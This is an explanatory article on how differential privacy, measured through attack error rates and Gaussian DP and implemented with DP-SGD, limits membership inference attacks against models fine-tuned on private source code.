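# Differential privacy against membership inference in models trained on code

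## Membership inference, differential privacy and models trained on code

In a membership inference attack, someone with access to a trained model and a piece of data tries to work out whether the model was trained on that data. For models of source code, the data might be a function, a file or a few hundred lines from a company's private repository. Differential privacy is the main defence that comes with a proof. The developer adds random noise during training, and the proof gives a limit on how much any single training example can have changed the model. A number called epsilon expresses this limit, and a smaller epsilon means stronger protection.

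Researchers developed membership inference and differential privacy around databases of people, where one row usually represents one patient. Source code is different because programmers often copy it.

### Two kinds of code model

A code completion model takes in source text as a sequence of tokens (fragments such as a keyword, a bracket or part of a variable name) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Repeating this step produces a line or a whole function. Many of these models can also fill a gap. At the software company JetBrains, the model receives the code before and after the gap and learns to produce what belongs in between (Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues, *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, 2026). Attackers usually treat one training example as a pair, which *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion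 Models via Adversarial Prompts* (2025) defines as a partial snippet and its expected completion.

A code analyser takes in code and returns a judgement. A typical example is a vulnerability detector, which classifies a function as vulnerable or not vulnerable. Developers make one by adding a classification head, a small extra network, to a pretrained transformer. *Llama-based source code vulnerability detection* (Ouchebara and Dupont, 2025) does this with Llama-3.1 8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, and a head whose single output is the probability that the function is vulnerable. *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (Liao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps for CodeBERT, an older and much smaller model with 125 million parameters. CodeBERT condenses the whole function into one vector, the head turns that vector into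 two raw scores, one per class, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Small models perform well at this task. *Data and Context Matter* (2025) compared five and found that models of CodeBERT's type, which process the input in both directions at once, generally beat those that work from left to right.

To train either kind on private code, developers usually start with a model already trained on a huge public corpus and continue training it on their own smaller one, which is called fine-tuning. Updating all the weights of a model with billions of parameters needs a great deal of memory, so many use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA freezes the original weights, adds two thin matrices, B and A, next to a chosen weight matrix W, and trains only those two. The layer then computes with W + BA. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. At rank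 8, which Grigorenko and colleagues chose for JetBrains's 4-billion-parameter model Mellum, B and A together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A privacy guarantee for such a run covers only the fine-tuning data, not code that was already in the public corpus.

Before training, developers split repositories into pieces. Vulnerability detectors mostly work on functions, and CodeBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so *Code Vulnerability Detection Across Different Programming Languages with AI Models* (2025) split longer functions. Completion models take longer pieces. The JetBrains dataset has 8 million training instances of up to 8,192 tokens each. A *record* is whatever the training run counts as one example, so a file of 20,000 tokens becomes three records when split at 8,192 tokens and forty when split at 512. The developer may have chosen the length only to save memory.

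### The membership game

Researchers define success at membership inference through a game, a device they borrowed from cryptography. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey whose title abbreviates "systematization of knowledge", collected the versions in use. The basic one goes like this:

1. A challenger draws a training set from some source of data, leaving one place free.
2. The challenger draws two more records and flips a fair coin. On heads the first record takes the free place; on tails the second does.
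3. The challenger trains the model.
4. The attacker receives the model and the first record, and guesses how the coin fell.

An attacker who ignores the model will be right half the time. Anything above that is leakage.

The risk that the game measures depends on who picks the record. If the challenger picks at random, it is the risk to an average record. If the attacker picks, it is the worst case, including the risk to a record unlike any other in the corpus. In the strongest version, the attacker also knows every other record in the training set. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, object that hardly any real attacker knows so much. They also object that the game uses a coin flip to decide what the model learns from, whereas a real developer trains once, on one dataset, so a record's membership is already fixed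 when the attacker tries to infer it. Salem and colleagues point out that flipping the coin before or after training is equivalent in the basic game, where all the records are drawn independently from one source. This second objection therefore matters mainly where records depend on one another, as copied code does.

### Scoring an attack

Suppose an attack scores eight snippets by how much each looks like a member. The four real members score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The four non-members score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The attacker calls everything above 0.5 a member.

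That catches three members out of four, a true-positive rate of 0.75. It also wrongly flags one non-member out of four, a false-positive rate of 0.25. The *membership advantage* is the first rate minus the second, here 0.5; guessing gives 0 and a perfect attack gives 1. The AUC (area under the curve) needs no threshold and is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. In the example, the member scores higher in thirteen of the sixteen possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

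If the attacker raises the threshold to 0.75, the attack catches only two members but flags no non-members. The advantage is still 0.5 and the AUC is unchanged, but this is a far better attack for anyone who needs to be sure that each flagged example is a member.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) ask researchers to report an attack's true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, because average accuracy can be misleading. An attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses on the rest has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time on every user, but the second is practically useless. They found the same problem in a real attack, which flags records on which the model has a low loss (the error that training minimises). Against an image classifier, it was right 60% of the time on a balanced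 test. But it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most accurate, and it identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

When few of the tested snippets come from the training set, most of the snippets an attack flags can be non-members, even if its advantage is high. In *Gotcha! This Model Uses My Code!*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) report a true-positive rate of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 for their attack on a Java completion model, which is an advantage of 0.85. If an attacker ran it on 10,000 snippets, of which 100 were in the training set, it would flag 95 members and 990 non-members, so about one flag in eleven would be correct. An attack that caught only a tenth of the members, but had a false-positive rate of 0.001, would flag ten members and about ten non-members, so about half its flags would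 be correct.

Measurements are also least reliable at the low end. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) re-examined LiRA, the attack that Carlini and colleagues proposed, and found that its precision drops substantially when members are rare and the model generalises well. The records it flags at extremely low false-positive rates also tend to change from one run to the next. Its scores still rank records usefully, so an auditor can learn something from the ordering even when the short list of "certain" members is unstable.

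### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy compares two training runs. One uses a dataset D; the other uses a *neighbouring* dataset D′, identical except for one record. Training involves chance, so each run could end in many different models. Write M for the training procedure and S for any set of possible results. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every S,

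Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its previous value, plus δ. Suppose that, without a certain record, the finished model has a 1% chance of completing a given prefix with one exact line. With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so including the record can raise that chance to at most about 2.7%, plus δ. With ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1.1%, plus δ. The δ allows for rare failures of the stricter bound. In *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide mostly by Google researchers, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues advise setting δ below one divided by the number of records.

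Some definitions of differential privacy treat two datasets as neighbours if they differ by adding or removing one record, and others if they differ by swapping one record for another. Ponomareva and colleagues count the swapping definition as roughly twice as strong at the same ε, so equal published values of ε may not be comparable.

The inequality requires no assumption about the attacker, who may know all the other records and have unlimited computing power. Humphries and colleagues find this strongest version of the membership game unrealistic, but it is useful for a defence because a limit on the best-informed attacker also holds for weaker ones. According to *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025), a limit on the success of this strong attack characterises differential privacy completely.

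The definition leaves open what counts as a "record". The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, equates this *unit of privacy* with the choice of definition for neighbouring datasets. For code, the unit could be a token window, a file, a repository or everything one developer wrote, and ε = 1 per window is a much weaker guarantee than ε = 1 per repository. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that protecting single examples may not stop a model from memorising what several examples from one person have in common, such as a bank account number. A database password pasted into six configuration files poses the same problem.

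### Why membership in a code corpus matters

The harm from membership inference is easy to see with medical data. If a developer trained a model only on records of patients with a certain infection, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set also learns their diagnosis. The harm is harder to explain for code, because the attacker already has the snippet and it is less obvious what else they could learn.

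Grigorenko and colleagues name two targets, a proprietary algorithm and a function with a known vulnerability. The vulnerable function is the more convincing example, because the flawed code may already be public in an old release of an open-source library, and the attacker learns that a particular company has it in its own repositories, and so perhaps in its products. With a proprietary algorithm, the attacker must already have a copy or a very good guess, and the test confirms that it is genuine. A third target is credentials. Code models can emit API keys, the secret strings that give a program access to a service, and Yang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a membership test to find out whether such a key was in the training data.

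For a lot of private code, membership inference reveals nothing harmful. A company's in-house model is expected to have learned from the company's code, and confirming that a routine sorting function was in the training data harms no one. The risk is concentrated in a small number of records, which is another reason to distrust averages taken over all of them.

Developers can also use membership inference to check whether a model was trained on their code without permission. Yang and colleagues note that some open-source licences rule out use in model training, and that developers may never have consented to it, so a positive result could serve as evidence of unauthorised training. Because a false positive could lead to a false accusation, developers need a low false-positive rate even more than an attacker does. Differential privacy protects the model's owner against both groups, since the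 noise that hides secret code from an attacker also makes it harder for developers to detect that their code was misused.

### Membership and extraction

Membership inference is a modest attack compared with extraction, in which the attacker gets the training code itself out of the model, and which theorists mostly call "reconstruction". *Data Reconstruction* (2024) calls membership inference the weaker threat because the attacker has to know the target example beforehand. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, observe that an attacker who can output a training record also knows that it was in the training data. The reverse does not hold in general.

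Levi and Dagan prove that the reverse does hold in one setting, where the attacker has designed the data source and so has a finite list of candidates that includes every training record. The attacker runs the membership test on each candidate and keeps those it flags. For n training records and a tolerated failure probability of δ (a separate quantity from the δ of differential privacy), the list has n²/δ entries and the test's false-positive rate must be of the order of δ²/n². For a thousand records and δ = 0.1, that is ten million candidates and roughly one false positive in a hundred million tests. No one could write such a list for free-form code, but a four-digit PIN in an otherwise known line has only 10,000 candidates, and in that case the two attacks are nearly the same.

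*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) describes membership as a single bit of information about a record, so a defence that hides this bit also defends against attacks that need to recover more. Salem and colleagues prove that differential privacy limits both membership inference and extraction, to a degree that depends on ε. They also prove that resistance to the basic, average-case membership game does not by itself limit extraction, because they define extraction with an attacker who knows all the other training records. A developer who has seen a few membership attacks fail therefore cannot conclude that extraction would fail too.

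Stopping extraction also seems to take less noise. Hayes and colleagues attacked image classifiers they had trained with differential privacy, giving the attacker every intermediate training step. On handwritten digits, the attack began to work well only between ε = 100 and ε = 1,000, and on small colour photographs, only between 1,000 and 10,000. An attacker with a shortlist of candidates would have an easier task, so these figures don't justify choosing an ε in the hundreds.

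Each of these limits applies to a single record. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its repositories, and forty files, each of them one record, contain the same date-parsing function, a few with the variables renamed. Neighbouring datasets differ in one record, so both contain the function at least thirty-nine times, and the theorem limits only what the fortieth copy adds. Humphries and colleagues make the general point that differential privacy restricts the effect of one sample, but related samples can still leak information about it. An attacker who wants to know whether the company trained on the function can use evidence from any copy. A proof about one record therefore does not establish how well the function is protected when it appears many times in the corpus.

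## What a given epsilon permits a membership attacker

If a record has no copies elsewhere in the corpus, the definition of differential privacy limits how reliably anyone can detect it. These limits can be derived in a few lines of algebra by treating membership inference as a hypothesis test, the standard statistical method for choosing between two explanations of one observation.

### The two inequalities

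Let D be a training set that contains a certain function, and D′ the same set without it. The attacker sees the finished model and must decide whether it was trained on D or D′. Any attack can be described by the set S of models for which the attacker answers "member". For all other models, the answer is "non-member". The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that training on D produces a model in S, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that training on D′ does.

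Those are the two probabilities that the definition compares, so

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The definition holds for every set of models and in both directions. It therefore also applies to the models outside S, with D and D′ exchanged:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the first inequality limits an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members to a true-positive rate of 2.7%. If the attacker flags half of the non-members, the first inequality gives a useless limit of 136%, but the second gives 82%.

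Wasserman and Zhou proved that differential privacy implies these limits when δ is 0. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) extended the result to any δ and proved the converse, that a procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if it satisfies both inequalities for every pair of neighbours and every S. The definition is therefore equivalent to the limits on attackers.

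### The limit on membership advantage

Humphries and colleagues obtain a limit on membership advantage by adding the two inequalities together. After rearranging, the sum is

(1 + e^ε) · (1 − TPR + FPR) ≥ 2(1 − δ),

and since the advantage is TPR − FPR, it follows that

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

Two earlier limits were looser. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017), which introduced membership advantage as a measure, proved that it is at most e^ε − 1. Once ε exceeds 0.69, this limit is above 1, which no attack's advantage can exceed anyway. *That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) improved the limit to 1 − e^−ε(1 − δ), which never exceeds 1. Both proofs use only one of the two inequalities and replace a rate with 1, its largest possible value. The second inequality rules out that extreme case, because an attacker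 who catches every member must also flag nearly every non-member.

With δ close to 0, the limits are as follows.

| ε | Advantage (Yeom and colleagues) | Advantage (Erlingsson and colleagues) | Advantage (Humphries and colleagues) | TPR at 0.1% FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.11% | 0.525 |
| 1 | no limit | 0.632 | 0.462 | 0.27% | 0.731 |
| 3 | no limit | 0.950 | 0.905 | 2.0% | 0.953 |
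| 8 | no limit | 0.9997 | 0.9993 | 99.97% | 0.9997 |
| 30 | no limit | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% | 1.000 |

At ε = 30, the limit on advantage differs from 1 by less than one part in a trillion. At a moderate ε of 3, the advantage could be as high as 0.9, but an attacker limited to a false-positive rate of 0.1% could identify at most about 2% of members. At that false-positive rate, the limit on the true-positive rate grows in proportion to e^ε and reaches 99.9% at about ε = 6.9.

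With δ = 0, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that a given record was in the training data by at most the same factor, e^ε. Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a company trained on a certain vulnerable function. The model can raise that to at most 2.7% at ε = 1, 17% at ε = 3, and 97% at ε = 8. In *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy*, Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) recommend choosing ε by first deciding what odds would be tolerable and then converting them. They note that there is still no standard approach to setting ε, partly because practitioners struggle to understand what it guarantees.

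These figures assume that the test and the guarantee use the same definition of neighbouring datasets. If the guarantee covers adding or removing one record, but the attacker must decide which of two candidate records the developer used, then D and D′ differ by one removal and one addition. The limit is then the one for 2ε, so at ε = 1 the advantage could reach 0.76 instead of 0.46.

No one can tighten the limit of Humphries and colleagues for δ = 0 without knowing more about the training procedure, because a very simple procedure reaches it. A program that answers "was this function in the training set?" truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1, satisfies ε-differential privacy. An attacker who believes its answer has exactly the maximum advantage. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), an analysis of the 2020 US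 census, makes the related point that only a procedure that uses its whole privacy budget to reveal one person's information gives an attacker the maximum power. Training a code model is very different, so the true limit on an attacker's advantage may be much lower.

### From a measured attack back to epsilon

The limit on AUC comes from drawing the two inequalities as a graph, with the false-positive rate across and the true-positive rate upwards. For δ = 0, the first inequality is a steep line that starts at the lower left corner, and the second is a shallow line that ends at the upper right corner. They cross where the false-positive rate is 1/(1 + e^ε) and the true-positive rate is e^ε/(1 + e^ε). No attack can go above these lines, so its AUC is at most the area underneath them, which is

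AUC ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

Rearranging this bound gives ε ≥ ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)). An attack with an AUC of 0.6 implies that ε is at least 0.41, an AUC of 0.75 implies at least 1.10, and an AUC of 0.9 implies at least 2.20. If a developer states that a training procedure has ε = 0.5, but an attacker reliably achieves an AUC of 0.75 in the membership game, then the proof or the software contains an error. A low AUC does not show that ε is small, because the attack may be weak.

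An attack's advantage, its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, can also be converted into a lower limit on ε. Erlingsson and colleagues did this for a simple classifier that they had trained with noise on shopping records. In their least noisy run, the proof gave ε = 100. The attack caught 8.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, which their formula converted into a lower limit of only 0.05. Putting the two rates into the first inequality, instead of using only their difference, gives ln(0.089/0.05), or about 0.58. This is ten times higher but still far below 100. The true ε lies between these limits, and researchers need better proofs or better attacks to narrow the gap.

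The calculation fails if members and non-members come from different sources. Erlingsson and colleagues imagine training images that all begin with a black pixel and test images that all begin with a white one. An attacker could separate them perfectly without learning anything from the model.

AUC can mislead in the same way as average accuracy. Suppose a company trains no model and publishes a random 1% of its private files. An attacker is certain about every published file and knows nothing about the rest, so the advantage is 0.01 and the AUC is 0.505. Both values look like excellent privacy, although thousands of files may be public. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) uses this kind of random sampling to show that AUC can misrepresent privacy. A limit on advantage has the same weakness. According to *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation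 DP-SGD* (2026), limiting the advantage to 0.10 by itself still allows a true-positive rate of up to 10.1% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A finer analysis of the same noisy training runs lowered that maximum to 0.92%.

### Gaussian differential privacy

Developers who train with differential privacy usually add Gaussian noise at each of hundreds or thousands of steps. A single pair of ε and δ describes the resulting privacy guarantee poorly. In *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Dong, Roth and Su (2019) propose instead using the whole curve of error rates that an attacker could achieve, and they single out a family of curves in which each curve is specified by one number, μ.

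Imagine that the attacker receives a single number instead of a model. If the record was not in the training set, the number comes from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the record was in the training set, the curve has the same shape but its centre is at μ. The best the attacker can do is to pick a threshold and answer "member" when the number is above it. Write α for the false-positive rate and Φ(x) for the probability that a draw from the first curve falls below x. Then

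TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + μ).

A training procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if distinguishing any two neighbouring datasets is at least as hard as distinguishing two unit-variance normal distributions whose means are μ apart. For these distributions, the AUC is the probability that a draw from the one with the higher mean exceeds a draw from the other, which is Φ(μ/√2). The largest advantage is 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, reached with the threshold halfway between the means. *A unified interpretation of the Gaussian mechanism for differential privacy* (2021) also finds that the worst-case AUC under Gaussian noise depends on a single quantity. Dong and colleagues describe μ = 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline. They call μ = 3 basically non-private, since an attacker can keep both kinds of error down to about 7%.

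The Gaussian trade-off curve suits noisy training for two reasons. First, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to the largest possible effect of one record divided by μ satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy exactly. Second, when a procedure combines many steps that each leak a little, its overall curve approaches the Gaussian one even if the curves for the individual steps have other shapes, much as the sum of many dice rolls approaches a bell curve.

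A single pair of ε and δ doesn't fully describe the privacy of a training run, because one run satisfies infinitely many pairs. With μ = 0.5, a formula in the same paper gives ε = 2 with δ = 0.00001, ε = 1 with δ = 0.007, and ε = 0 with δ = 0.197. Developers normally publish a pair like the first. Given only that pair, the attacker's advantage could be as high as 0.76. Putting the third pair into the formula of Humphries and colleagues lowers that limit to 0.197.

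Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that developers should publish μ, and they tabulate the conversion for ε up to 10. The next table uses their values of μ, except at ε = 30, where μ comes from the formula by Dong and colleagues. In each cell, the first figure is the limit from ε alone and the second is the limit for a run that matches the Gaussian curve.

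| ε at δ = 0.00001 | μ | Advantage | TPR at 0.1% FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.46 / 0.11 | 0.27% / 0.24% | 0.73 / 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 / 0.20 | 0.74% / 0.48% | 0.88 / 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.35 | 5.5% / 1.5% | 0.98 / 0.74 |
| 8 | 1.67 | 0.999 / 0.60 | 99.97% / 7.8% | 0.9997 / 0.88 |
| 30 | 4.66 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 100% / 94% | 1.00 / 0.9995 |

The table's two limits on the true-positive rate differ most at ε = 8, a common choice in published experiments. Gomez and colleagues re-examined an image classifier that another team had trained at that value. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the limit on the share of members an attacker could catch was more than 99.9% when calculated from ε and δ alone, but 61% when calculated from the full curve for the same model.

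Publishing μ also makes guarantees easier to compare, because ε depends on the choice of δ, and developers tend to choose a smaller δ for a larger dataset. For Gaussian noise, ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is slightly more private than ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, despite its larger ε.

The Gaussian curve does not fit every procedure. As a rule of thumb, Gomez and colleagues suggest that it fits a training run well when the run has at least 400 steps and the noise has a standard deviation at least twice the largest contribution one record can make to a step. Under those conditions, μ overstates the possible advantage by at most two percentage points. With less noise, a developer should check the fit or publish the whole curve. If only one (ε, δ) pair with a positive δ is known for a procedure, the procedure might reveal a record outright with probability δ, and then no finite μ is valid.

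### What the attacker may know, and what remains unprotected

The proof holds even if the attacker knows every other record, the training program and its settings, and the model's final weights. Only the random numbers used in training and whether the developer used the record in question must stay secret.

Most attackers on a code model see much less. They may be able to request completions or submit functions to a vulnerability detector, without access to the weights. The same limits apply to them, because Dong and colleagues prove that further processing of a private result cannot make two datasets easier to tell apart. Completions, detector outputs and compressed copies of the model all come from such processing.

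*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) describes the guarantee as a limit on the additional risk that a secret will come out. If a fact could be learned without a given record, the record adds little risk and the guarantee does not hide the fact. Suppose that 600 of a company's services call the same internal payment system by the same unusual function name. A model fine-tuned on their code will probably learn to suggest the name, and would do so even if any one file were missing. An outsider who sees the suggestion learns something about the company, but the guarantee still holds.

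*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) notes that differential privacy leaves inferences about the population possible, and that the European Data Protection Board's anonymisation guidelines accept them. For personal data, this is usually intended. A medical study should reveal that smoking causes cancer, even though this also reveals something about each smoker. Such inferences are more of a problem for a company, because what its files have in common may be what it wants to keep secret.

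### The dispute over large values of epsilon

Developers often choose values of ε for which the first table shows almost no protection. In *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) report that values of 7 and above are common in industry, and call the theoretical guarantee at that level "essentially vacuous". Yet researchers have repeatedly found that the strongest known attacks do badly against models trained with ε of 8 or more.

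Lowy and colleagues attribute this to how little real attackers know. They define a weaker guarantee, practical membership privacy, for an attacker who knows a pool of records and knows that the developer trained on a random half of it, but not which half. The attacker's uncertainty about the other records acts like additional noise, which makes the effect of any one record harder to detect. They tested this on the exponential mechanism, a procedure that picks one option from a list at random while favouring the better ones. For some pools, the effective ε against this attacker was 75 times smaller than the official one. An official ε of 7.5 would allow a worst-case attacker to be right 99.9% of the time, but this attacker only 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

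The factor of 75 is a favourable case, obtained on simulated data with a much simpler procedure than training a neural network. The protection weakened as the data became more spread out, because unusual records are easier to spot. Lowy and colleagues assume that all the records in the pool are distinct, which is false for a corpus that contains copied code. They also prove that a procedure can satisfy their weaker guarantee without satisfying ordinary differential privacy at any finite ε.

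Critics reply that success against known attacks doesn't show that a model would resist others. *Stolen Memories* (2019) tested an attack based on internal weights against models trained with differential privacy, and concluded that the practical benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted". *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) argues that at large ε the formal guarantee fades and developers have to check the protection by experiment. It calls this a major shortcoming, because the main attraction of a formal guarantee was that no one would need to check. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) is more favourable. It counts the growing literature on attacks and audits as an advantage of differential privacy, because that literature connects the worst-case guarantee to the risks researchers observe.

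As the critics say, such experiments cannot replace a proof, because someone may invent a better attack after a company has released a model's weights and can no longer take them back. But the Gaussian limits show that part of the apparent gap between theory and practice came from summarising the theory in one number. If a training run matches the Gaussian curve at ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, then provably no attacker, however well informed, can identify more than 7.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

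At ε = 30, the value Grigorenko and colleagues used for a completion model, the corresponding limit is 94%. A model trained at that level may still resist every attack tried so far, but almost all of that resistance would come from the attackers' weakness or from features of the training run that the proof does not cover.

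## How DP-SGD arrives at its epsilon

Developers usually obtain such a guarantee for a neural network by training it with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that most software still follows.

Ordinary training takes thousands of steps. Each step computes the gradient (the direction in which changing the weights would increase the loss fastest) on a batch of records and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. DP-SGD limits how much each record can contribute to that move and adds random noise. A separate calculation, the privacy accountant, then computes ε and δ from the amount of noise, the sampling rate and the number of steps.

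Abadi and colleagues rejected the simpler approach of training normally and adding noise to the finished weights, because there is generally no useful, tight limit on how far one record can shift the final weights of a neural network. Adding enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model.

### One training step

Suppose the training set has N records. The developer chooses a sampling rate q, a clipping norm C and a noise multiplier σ. Each step then goes as follows:

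1. Every record enters the batch with probability q, independently of all the others. This is called Poisson sampling. The batch size varies from step to step, with an average of L = qN.
2. The program computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. It measures the length of each gradient and shrinks any that is longer than C to exactly C, keeping the direction. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.
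4. It adds up the clipped gradients. To every coordinate of the sum it adds an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σC.
5. It divides the result by L and updates the weights.

In one line, where gᵢ is the gradient of record i, the noisy gradient is

g̃ = (1/L) · (Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + N(0, σ²C²I)).

The second operation adds the most computation. Ordinary training needs only the average gradient of the batch, which takes far less work to compute than hundreds of separate gradients.

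### Why clipping makes the noise sufficient

The *sensitivity* of a calculation is the most its result can change when one record is added to or removed from the dataset. The *Gaussian mechanism* hides that change by adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation proportional to the sensitivity. In DP-SGD, the calculation is the sum of the clipped gradients. Adding or removing a record changes this sum by a vector of length at most C, so the sensitivity is C and the noise has standard deviation σC.

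Without clipping, the sensitivity would have no limit. A file containing a long table of hexadecimal constants might produce a gradient a hundred times longer than an ordinary file's, and noise that hides ordinary files would not hide it. Many developers also clip gradients in ordinary training to keep it stable, but there they can clip the average of the batch. DP-SGD has to clip each record's gradient before averaging, because a single very large gradient could determine the direction of the average, and clipping afterwards would shorten the average without removing that record's influence.

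The noise has the same spread in every direction, so an attacker learns only from the output along the direction of the extra gradient. Along that direction, the attacker has to tell a normal distribution centred on 0 from one centred on C, both with standard deviation σC. Dividing by C puts the centres 1 apart and makes the standard deviation σ. The difficulty of telling them apart therefore depends on neither C nor the number of weights in the model. A step on a batch known to include the record satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 1/σ, as Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019) note in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*.

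C therefore has no effect on ε, because DP-SGD scales the noise in proportion to C. Catal, Rani and Gall (2025) fine-tuned six code models with DP-SGD and write in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* that a smaller C gives stronger privacy, which would be true if the noise stayed at a fixed absolute level. C does affect the quality of the model. If C is too small, the sum of the clipped gradients may point in a very different direction from the true gradient, and if it is too large, DP-SGD adds more noise than it needs to. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients.

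### Sampling, composition and post-processing

The guarantee for a single step becomes stronger when the attacker does not know whether the record was in the batch. At q = 1/100, a record has no influence at all on 99 steps out of 100. If a step is (ε, δ)-differentially private for the records in its batch, then for the whole dataset its ε falls to

log(1 − q + q·e^ε),

and its δ falls to qδ. This is *amplification by subsampling*. Choquette-Choo, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms*, point out that the gain depends heavily on the starting value. With q = 1/100, an ε of 0.1 falls about 95-fold, to 0.00105, but an ε of 5 falls only to 0.91. Developers who use very little noise therefore lose much of the benefit of sampling.

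Training consists of many steps, and every step uses the data again. *Composition* is the rule for combining their costs. The simplest version adds up the ε values and the δ values, so T identical steps cost Tε and Tδ. A later result, called advanced composition, has a leading term that grows with √T instead of T:

ε′ = ε·√(2T·log(1/δ′)) + Tε(e^ε − 1),

at a total failure probability of Tδ + δ′, where the developer may choose δ′. It is a large improvement when each step has a small ε. When the steps have an ε above 1, the second term dominates and the formula can be worse than simple addition.

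Composition also holds when each step depends on the results of earlier ones. This is essential for training, because every gradient depends on the current weights, which earlier batches helped determine.

Processing a noisy gradient further cannot weaken the privacy guarantee. Most developers of language models use Adam or a variant of it. Adam is an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight. Bu and colleagues show that it has the same guarantee as plain gradient descent, as long as it receives only the noisy gradients. Catal and colleagues and Grigorenko and colleagues both trained their code models with AdamW, a variant of Adam.

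### Privacy accountants

The *privacy loss* of a training result is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the record to its probability without the record. A loss of 0 means the result gives the attacker no information about membership. The loss is random because the noise is random. When a program takes many steps, their losses add up. An ideal accountant would compute the whole distribution of the total loss and use it to work out which pairs of ε and δ hold.

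The composition rules fall short of this because they reduce each step to a single (ε, δ) pair before combining the steps, and a single pair describes Gaussian noise poorly. Another problem, noted in *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017), is that each repeated use of advanced composition brings a new choice of pairs, and the possibilities soon become unmanageable.

Abadi and colleagues avoided this with the *moments accountant*. It summarises the privacy loss by its moments, which are averages of e^(λ × loss) for a range of positive numbers λ. The logarithms of these averages add up exactly or can be safely bounded by adding them, so the accountant keeps one running total α(λ) for each λ. At the end, it converts the totals into a guarantee:

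δ = the smallest value, over all λ, of exp(α(λ) − λε).

The moments accountant also uses the fact that the noise is Gaussian, which the general composition rules do not use. Its improved proof gives a lower ε for the same training run. For q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, the best earlier method gave ε = 9.34, while the moments accountant gave 1.26. After 40,000 steps, the figures were 24.22 and 2.55.

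Mironov turned this bookkeeping device into a definition of privacy. *Rényi differential privacy* limits the Rényi divergence between two distributions, a standard measure of distance with an adjustable order. At any fixed order, the limits for successive steps add up, even if the steps are of different kinds. For DP-SGD, each order is λ + 1, where λ is the value used in the moments accountant, and the original conversion gives the same ε. The main gain was that developers could combine training with other noisy calculations on the same data and convert to ε and δ only once, at the end.

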